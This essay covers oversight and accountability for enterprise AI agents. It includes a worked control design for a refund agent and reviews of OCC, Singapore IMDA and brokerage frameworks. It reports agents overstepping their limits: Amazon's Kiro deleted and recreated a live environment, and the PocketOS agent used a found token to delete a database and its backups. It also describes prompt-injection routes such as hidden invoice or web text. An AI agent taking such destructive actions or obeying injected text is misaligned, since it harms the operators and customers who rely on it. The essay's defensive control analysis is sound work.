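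An action log, which other software records when the agent uses a tool, is more reliable than the agent's own account. It includes the command, the time and the credential. At PocketOS, the important entry was a single request to Railway to delete a volume. Nobody needs the agent's account to establish that this request destroyed the data. To make the log useful later, a company should also keep the agent's instructions, the documents it had read and the model version, and store everything where the agent can't alter it.

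Logs record which credential was used, but not necessarily who used it. The attackers at Binance used one engineer's computer and another engineer's credentials, so a log that recorded only the credentials would have pointed to someone who did not make the transfers. If an agent uses an employee's login, the log may attribute the agent's actions to that employee, who then has to prove otherwise.

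A log also doesn't explain why an agent chose one action over another. An investigator can rerun a credit model with one fact changed, but an agent may give different answers to identical requests, so one rerun proves little. The investigator has to compare rates. Suppose an agent approves an application in 70 of 100 runs, and in 50 of 100 runs after the investigator changes only the applicant's college. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

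√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 6.8 points

The difference is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This gives a regulator evidence that the college mattered. But the test requires the old version of the model, which the vendor may have retired by the time anyone complains.

A company can often describe what an agent did in more detail than it could for an employee, but it has much weaker grounds for telling an applicant why they were refused.

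### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Human review works best for a small number of important decisions, because reviewers soon approve an agent's requests by reflex. One such decision is whether to give an agent access to live systems, which Amazon began reviewing more strictly after an outage in December 2025.

The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to the Financial Times, it lasted 13 hours and happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Kiro's solution to a problem was to "delete and recreate the environment".

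Amazon disputed this account in a public reply. It described the event as "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said this could have happened with any developer tool or with none. It also said that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon explained that Kiro normally asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

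Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same mistake, but that in this case an AI agent did. The two explanations are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible but Kiro still chose it. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less drastic repair, though outsiders can't test that.

"User error" is also an odd description of a problem that Amazon fixed by changing its own procedures. The agent had the same permissions as a human operator, and The Decoder reports that Amazon did not require a second person to approve the agent's changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. An unnamed employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". By Thompson's standard, the managers who had not required peer review bear some responsibility, because they should have expected that someone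 would eventually have too much access.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". After Knight Capital's collapse, the SEC could demand the records and publish what it found. Here, only Amazon could reconstruct the events, and it had also built the agent, employed the engineer and run the service.

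Peer review of access works only if the reviewer knows what the access allows, and at PocketOS even the people who created the token didn't know. The Binance token was probably useful for an engineer's ordinary work, so a reviewer might well have approved it.

### Finding one owner

A company can still have a named owner, but it has to create that role deliberately. Four companies contributed to the PocketOS accident. PocketOS stored the token, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway ran a system that deleted live data and backups on a single request. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway had encouraged customers to use AI coding agents, so it had reason to expect that agents would use its service.

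Each company could blame another, which is the problem of many hands again. But PocketOS could have made someone responsible for knowing every credential the agent could reach and what each one allowed, and that person would not have needed to understand the model. Replit's customers were less able to do the same, because they could not change how Replit had arranged its databases.

An owner also has to hear about problems, and Segal noticed an obstacle to this in the Binance case. An employee who suspects that a job interview infected their work computer can't report it without admitting that they were looking for another job. Segal had no evidence that this delayed anyone at Binance, but he suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such employees. The same reasoning applies to an employee who gave an agent more access than company policy allowed.

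### Models, software, vendors or staff

Who should own an agent depends partly on how the company classifies it. Hsu once asked three banks how they were managing essentially the same AI product. One treated it as a model and gave it to the model risk team. Another treated it as software and put its technology staff in charge. The third was buying it from a vendor and used its procedures for outside suppliers.

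Hsu thinks each bank was partly right, which is dangerous because the model risk team may overlook what the agent can do with its tools, and the technology staff may not test its answers. He calls this a category error and compares it to the way banks assessed the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management before it collapsed in 1998. They treated its derivatives much like ordinary business loans because both were "credit risk". Similarly, before 2008 many investors treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe.

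Hsu thinks using all three frameworks at once may not help, because they could still miss features specific to AI. A bank can instead combine parts of them for each use, or write a separate framework for AI. Hsu doesn't claim that one approach is best for every bank, but he wants banks to judge their choice by results and revisit it often.

US regulators have excluded AI agents from SR 26-2, but Hsu points out that this leaves banks asking what does apply. He would like the industry to write detailed standards before a crisis prompts regulators to impose blunt ones. Financial firms wrote their own standards after a collapse in 1998, and regulators largely adopted them. That precedent is only partly encouraging because the firms acted only after the collapse. Firms that write their own standards also have a reason to keep them lenient.

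The incidents give some support to the older categories. Ordinary software controls would have prevented or limited the damage at Replit, AWS and PocketOS, because all three accidents depended on a program having access it didn't need. Engineers were separating test systems from live ones and storing backups separately long before AI agents existed. But a missing database is easy to notice and makes a good news story, while an agent that gives slightly wrong advice to thousands of customers may never appear in a list of incidents. Software controls would do little about that kind of failure.

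Hsu's essay also mentions a fourth possibility, managing agents somewhat like employees. A new employee gets limited permissions and a supervisor, and may earn more authority over time. SaaStr recommended the same approach after its accident. This is a sensible way to decide on access, but people also behave well because they care about their reputation and want to keep their jobs. The loan officers studied by Hertzberg and colleagues reported more bad news when hiding it could hurt their careers. A company can retrain or replace an agent, but it can't rely on the agent to care about its reputation or its job.

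Legal scholar Noam Kolt examined this comparison in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), using agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and the economic theory of the same relationship. Delegating work creates familiar problems because the agent may know more than the person it serves, has discretion over how to do the job, and may not be loyal. Lemkin had the first problem when he had to decide whether to believe that his data was gone, and PocketOS had the second when its agent decided to use a token it had found. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice isn't loyal to the company in any useful sense, even if it has no interests of its own.

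Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for AI agents, which act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons people can't easily interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to determine who is liable for them. This is a better use of the comparison than treating software as a member of staff, because it keeps attention on the people who delegated the work. It doesn't settle how to divide liability among companies like the four in the PocketOS case.

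Some existing rules apply whether an AI agent is treated as a model, software or a vendor. Hsu gives the example of an agent that is instructed to maximize returns, researches shares on the web and trades through a brokerage account without further human involvement. He argues that the frameworks for all three categories can't handle its risks. But Rule 15c3-5 would still require the broker that sends the agent's orders to an exchange to check their price and size and the customer's credit limit, as it would for a person. These checks would stop an order for more shares than the customer could afford, but they wouldn't reveal that the agent had chosen the shares because of hidden text on a web page.

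## An oversight design for an enterprise AI agent

Several older controls still work for an AI agent if a company keeps the agent's job narrow. An imaginary online retailer that uses an agent to decide refund claims shows how these controls might fit together. On a normal day the retailer receives 1,200 claims, of which the agent approves 900, refuses 240 and refers 60 to employees. The average approved refund is $50, so the agent pays out about $45,000 a day, including about $5,000 in the busiest hour.

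| Control | Takes in | Does | Produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Refund policy | Allows five actions and denies all others | A short list of tools | The list includes something open-ended, such as running code |
| Identity and access | Claim number | Opens only that claim's records | A credential that identifies the agent | Someone gives the agent a broader credential |
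| Hard block on each refund | Refund request | Rejects duplicates and anything above $200 or the price paid | A payment or a rejection | Many small wrong refunds pass |
| Hard block on the total | Sum of recent refunds | Stops the agent at $10,000 an hour or $60,000 a day | A halt that only a person can lift | The sum leaves out pending refunds |
| Independent log | Events from the order and payment software | Stores them where the agent can't edit them | A history of each claim | The log omits what the agent had read |
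| Monitoring | The log | Compares payments and refusals with normal levels | Alerts for the supervisor on duty | A broken data feed looks like a quiet day |
| Kill switch | A supervisor's command | Revokes credentials and freezes pending refunds | A stopped agent and a queue of claims | Nobody dares to use it |
| Sampling | Random finished claims | Has an employee decide them again | An estimated error rate | The employee copies the agent's answer |
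| Customer appeal | A customer's objection | Has an employee with authority decide again | A new decision and a recorded cause | Customers give up |
| Named owner | Reports from the other controls | Sets limits and orders repairs | Decisions that one person must justify | The owner lacks power or has the wrong incentives |
| Change control | A proposed change | Tests it on old claims, then on a few new ones | An approved or rejected version | The vendor changes the model without notice |

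### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a customer reports that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The retailer's software opens a claim and gives the agent a credential that works only for that claim and expires after 15 minutes. The agent can read the order, ask the customer a question, approve a refund, refuse it with a reason, or refer the claim to an employee. If it approves the refund, the payment software checks the request against the limits and returns the money to the card the customer used.

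The software around the agent enforces these restrictions, so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this approach. It also recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a person or department, and no more access than the employee who authorized it.

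The narrow credential makes prompt injection less dangerous. The refund agent has the same "lethal trifecta" as the invoice agent, but its credential lets it open only the records of the customer whose claim it is handling. An attacker who tricked it would mostly see their own data, though they might still get an undeserved refund.

One identity can also cover several pieces of software. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article, points out that a "single" agent is often a group of copies running on more than one model. After an accident, investigators must work out which copy acted. The retailer therefore records which model version and which copy made each decision, and under what instructions.

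### How much money the agent can lose

Suppose a fault reopens thousands of refused claims and the agent starts approving them, at 20 a minute and up to $200 each. If an employee notices after 30 minutes, the bound used for Knight Capital puts the possible loss at

20 × $200 × 30 = $120,000

The hourly block reduces this to $10,000 in any one hour. At $4,000 a minute, the agent would reach the limit in two and a half minutes, probably before anyone had read an alert.

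For the block to work, the programmers must apply it to any 60-minute period, because a limit that resets on the hour would allow $10,000 just before 2:00 and another $10,000 just after. The total must also include refunds that the software has approved but not yet sent. If 20 copies of the agent read the total as $9,900 at the same moment and each then adds a $200 refund, the total reaches $13,900.

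The agent must also stop when it reaches the limit and stay stopped until a person restarts it, as with the throttle in the EU's trading rules. If the hourly limit were the only limit and refunds resumed whenever the total fell below it, the fault could cost $80,000 over an unattended eight-hour night.

A slower problem could stay under the hourly limit even at the busiest time. Suppose customers share a phrase that gets the agent to approve any refund, and 20 of them an hour use it to get $200 each. At $4,000 an hour, this would cost $192,000 over a weekend, but the $60,000 daily block would stop the agent in under four hours, after about $15,000 in wrong refunds.

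Limits can also delay legitimate payments. If the retailer recalls a $60 heater and 300 customers claim refunds within an hour, the total is $18,000. The owner can raise the limit with a second manager's approval, but the increase expires after a day. Citigroup left a temporary change to one of its trading limits in place for more than two years.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses a similar limit for an agent that runs its payroll, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Each month the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent blocks any transfer above the ceiling.

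### Stopping the agent and working without it

A kill switch has to deal with actions the agent has already started. Padala, who writes about agents that handle money, recommends blocking new actions, following a set procedure for unfinished ones, and making sure the stop command reaches every part of the system that can affect the outside world.

The retailer's payment software therefore waits ten minutes before sending an approved refund, a delay customers will hardly notice. In the runaway example, the hourly block stops the agent within two and a half minutes, before any of the wrong refunds have been sent. If the block also freezes those refunds automatically, the retailer may lose nothing.

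Any supervisor on duty can use the kill switch without asking permission, which avoids the kind of delay that hurt Knight. Only the owner can restart the agent. If the limit-checking software breaks, refunds stop. Engineers call this failing closed. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends it after testing a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a breaker that stops repetitive loops. The tests were small demonstrations in code, so they can't show how employees would behave in an emergency.

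Once the agent stops, employees have to handle the claims. At five minutes each, 1,200 claims a day would take 100 hours, which would require about 17 employees each doing six hours of careful work. The retailer no longer has that many. It could use a fixed rule to pay claims under $30 from customers with no other refund that year, and leave the rest in a queue. IMDA also warns that employees may forget how to do a job that agents have taken over. At the retailer, at least the employees who handle referred claims stay in practice.

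### When the agent refuses valid claims

A limit on payments can't detect claims that the agent wrongly refuses. Suppose the retailer accepts claims for 30 days after a purchase, and a model update makes the agent read every date in the American order. A British customer who bought a lamp on November 3, written 03/11, now appears to have bought it on March 11, so the agent refuses the claim as too late. It can't misread 25/11 this way, so many other British customers still get their money.

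The retailer receives 150 claims a day from countries that write the day before the month, and the agent now wrongly refuses 40 of them. At $50 each, customers lose $2,000 a day, or $120,000 over 60 days. The runaway agent could have paid out that much in half an hour. The wrong refusals also lower the retailer's refund costs, which a manager might take as good news.

Monitoring could reveal the problem if it tracks refusals by customers' country. Total refusals rise only from 240 to 280 a day, which could happen in a busy week, but refusals in the affected countries rise from 30 to 70. But the retailer has to think of that comparison in advance, and the next fault may affect a different group.

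Sampling doesn't depend on guessing the right group. Every day an employee takes 20 random refusals and decides them again from the original order and messages, before seeing the agent's reason. Suppose five of the usual 240 refusals are wrong. With the date fault, 45 of 280 are wrong, so the probability *p* that a sampled refusal is wrong rises from about 2% to 16%. The chance of finding exactly *k* wrong refusals in the sample is approximately

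[20! / (*k*!(20 − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

The retailer investigates if it finds three or more. Normally, this threshold causes a false alarm about once every four months. With the date fault, the chance of an alarm is about 65% a day and more than 95% within three days.

The employee must sample refusals separately. Even with the fault, a random sample of 20 from all 1,200 claims would contain only 0.75 wrong refusals on average.

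Appeals are another way to find the error. The refusal message includes the rule and the fact behind the decision, for example that the customer bought the lamp on March 11. The customer can see that the date is wrong and ask for a person to decide. IMDA similarly recommends giving customers a human contact for decisions they are unhappy with.

If a tenth of the wrongly refused customers appeal, employees will see four such cases a day. An employee who overturns a refusal records the cause, and if three refusals overturned within a month have the same cause, the owner must look for others like them. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of Robodebt, where people won their own cases but the government kept using the same method on everyone else.

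The log then shows which claims the agent rejected as late after the update, so the retailer can pay those customers without waiting for them to complain. Paying them is usually easier than recovering a wrong refund, because the retailer still has the money.

Change control might have prevented the problem. Before accepting a new model, the retailer runs it on 500 old claims for which employees have established the right answers. If those claims resemble current ones, the date fault would turn about 17 approvals into refusals. The test would miss the fault if all the claims came from American customers.

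IMDA recommends a review when models, tools, the business or regulations change, and when there is unusual behavior. The retailer also repeats its test every night in case the vendor has changed the model without warning. A version that passes handles 5% of new claims for a few days before it handles the rest.

### Who owns the refund agent

The owner is the retailer's head of customer service. She approves the limits, receives a weekly report and can stop the agent. She also has a budget for repairs, because an owner who has to ask another department to fix a fault may wait as long as Two Sigma's employees did.

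American Banker suggests that banks check whether they can name the individual accountable for each agent in their critical processes without first making a phone call. A committee or department doesn't count. The retailer would pass, but naming an owner isn't enough. If her bonus depends on reducing refund costs, she has little reason to look for wrong refusals. The employees who sample decisions therefore report to internal audit, which can make her suspend refusals until she fixes a problem. This gives them the standing they need for effective challenge.

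The owner also has to settle conflicts between agents. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Both may be working as their designers intended, but if nobody has decided which goal comes first, the support agent could promise customers refunds that the other agent then blocks.

### Cost, delay and untested parts

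The estimates below leave out software, the vendor's fees and the cost of building the system.

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred claims | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Sampling 20 refusals and 20 approvals | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Appeals from a tenth of refused customers | 24 | 15 | 6 |
| Alerts and kill switch drills | | | 2 |
| Testing, access checks and repairs | | | 4 |
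| Owner's time | | | 1 |
| Total | | | 27 |

If engineers and the owner cost $100 an hour and everyone else costs $40, the total is $1,380 a day, or $1.15 per claim. Deciding every claim by hand would take about 100 hours and cost $4,000. The design needs a little over a quarter of those hours.

A small shop would save less. With 30 claims a day, it might have only six refusals and could check them all. It would still need an owner and someone to maintain the software. A retailer with ten times as many claims could still sample only 20 refusals a day and have almost the same chance of detecting a given error rate.

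The hard blocks also save the retailer from paying about five full-time employees to watch the agent around the clock. Such people can be hard to find. The Risk.net article *Keeping the robots honest* described a shortage of human monitors for algorithmic trading.

Most customers who get a refund wait an extra ten minutes for it. Referred claims may wait until the next working day, and model updates may wait a week for testing. A false alarm would cause the longest delay, because every refund would stop until someone had checked the agent.

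Nobody has tested this combination of controls. The evidence is best for the hard blocks, since a hard block at Citigroup stopped more than half of a mistaken $444 billion order. Sampling is less certain because the calculation assumes employees recognize every wrong refusal they see. If they recognize only half, the retailer needs almost two weeks to have a 95% chance of an alarm. The share of customers who would appeal and the threshold of three overturned refusals are both guesses.

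The retailer could test much of this before relying on it. It could plant the date error in a copy of the agent, run the copy on old claims and see how long each control takes to find the problem. It could also hide wrong refusals among the files that employees sample and see how long those take to find.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework that covers many of the same topics. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a bulletin for bank examiners, and "super intelligence" in the title means AI. The OCC adopted the term after an executive order and applies it to existing technology, including ordinary banking software that uses AI. The framework has 16 components in six pillars.

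| Pillar | What examiners consider | Matching part of the refund design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Permitted actions |
| Risk | The consequences if it is wrong | Estimates of lost money and wrong refusals |
| Control | What prevents unsafe actions | Credentials, hard blocks and referral to employees |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Monitoring and the named owner |
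| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Kill switch and the plan for unprocessed claims |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | Log, sampling and tests of changes |

Customer appeals have no pillar of their own, although the framework suggests that internal reports might cover compensation for customers.

The OCC suggests that banks could classify a system by the consequences of failure, the amount of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much the system decides or does in place of a person. These factors matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, the refund agent deserves close attention even though each payment is small, because it acts without approval and can wrongly refuse many people.

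Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists customer impact and reversibility among the possible factors. These are broader than SR 26-2's focus on financial consequences. A bank that judged the date fault only by its own losses might consider it harmless.

The framework also restores roles for people whom SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests that boards and senior managers could name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, and require approval at important stages, such as before release. It also recommends monitoring rare but serious events as well as average performance.

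But banks don't have to do any of this. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster points out that it still indicates what examiners may ask about. Cautious banks will probably prepare answers, though a bank that hasn't can truthfully reply that the framework doesn't apply to banks.

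### Singapore's framework and US brokerage rules

Singapore's framework is for any organization that uses agents, so it would cover the retailer if it operated there. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. The framework is also voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

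It is more practical than the OCC's framework because it includes companies' own examples. Dayos, a software company, replaced its IT help desk system with an agent and sorted requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%.

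Dayos audits a selection of the automatic decisions every two weeks. That may be fine for password resets, which users can easily repeat. The same schedule would let the refund agent wrongly refuse 560 customers between audits. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licenses, but the case study doesn't give the number of mistakes the audits found, so readers can't tell how well the audits work.

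IMDA suggests checking whether human reviewers are paying attention by measuring how quickly they decide and how often they overrule the agent. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything by reflex or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Planting known errors among the cases would distinguish between the two.

Agents at US brokerages face binding rules, though regulators wrote most of these rules before agents existed. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might exceed their intended authority and that people might have trouble tracing their decisions over several steps. The refund agent's credentials and log address these risks.

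Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warned that brokers and investment advisers take a significant legal risk if they use agents without meaningful human oversight and review. The retailer's design, in which nobody reviews most decisions beforehand, might therefore be unsuitable for a broker's agent that chooses investments. Having a person approve every trade could formally satisfy the rules without catching many bad trades.

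### Borrowing from traders and bank examiners

Much of the refund design comes from algorithmic trading. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the essayist meelod defends this kind of borrowing with the example of Knight Capital. The essay argues that once a system takes actions, a company should stop trying to approve each action and instead design the conditions under which the system can act. The retailer does this by prohibiting refunds that exceed $200 or go to a new card.

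Computer Weekly reported that the Bank of England was also considering trading kill switches for AI failures (*Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, July 2026).

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, although recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. An advantage of this approach is that examiners can ask about wrong refusals as easily as about lost money.

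The main objection to both proposals is that most companies lack the outside oversight that banks and trading firms have. A stock exchange sits outside the firm, sees every order and can halt trading. Orders use common data formats, so a regulator can combine records from many firms. Large banks have supervisors who work with them all year. If the retailer's controls fail, there may be no outsider able to notice.

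A payment processor could fill part of this gap for refunds. It already receives every refund from the retailer in a standard format, and it could enforce the $10,000 limit so that nobody at the retailer could quietly raise it. But it sees only payments, so it would never learn that the agent had refused a customer. There may be no comparable outsider for an agent that answers legal questions or screens job applicants.

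Finance is also a less settled model than it may appear. *Keeping the robots honest* quotes Jason Conn, who managed electronic trading risk at Citi: "There's no script for algo trading risk management." *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk that agents will go rogue.

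These objections matter more for accountability than for the hard blocks, which a company can build without an exchange or a regulator. The retailer's owner answers to her own employer, which may prefer not to hear about wrong refusals.

### Outside scrutiny in practice

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every regular bank examination. They ask whether the bank has a kill switch and a documented backup plan, which employees may step in when a system fails, and how the bank would separate itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised.

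AI tools might also use data they have no permission to see. The refund agent's credentials would help a bank check for this, because the software could show the records opened with each credential.

So far the examiners are mainly gathering facts and have not required particular practices. A bank still has to explain itself to someone with legal power over it, which meets an important part of Bovens's definition. But the public learns little because examination findings are confidential.

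Two AI developers have voluntarily brought in outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto the METR employees' reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

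These evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can, but they depend on the companies' cooperation, while an examiner can question a bank without its permission. The evaluators also study the developers and their models, so they wouldn't discover that one retailer's agent was misreading dates.

The retailer's customers have one outside forum, the card issuer. Someone who paid by card can ask it to reverse the charge, and the retailer then has to produce evidence or risk losing the money. Card networks can also penalize sellers that have too many disputes, which gives the retailer a reason to look for a pattern in them. But many customers won't start a dispute over a $50 lamp, especially if they believe the agent's explanation that they applied too late.
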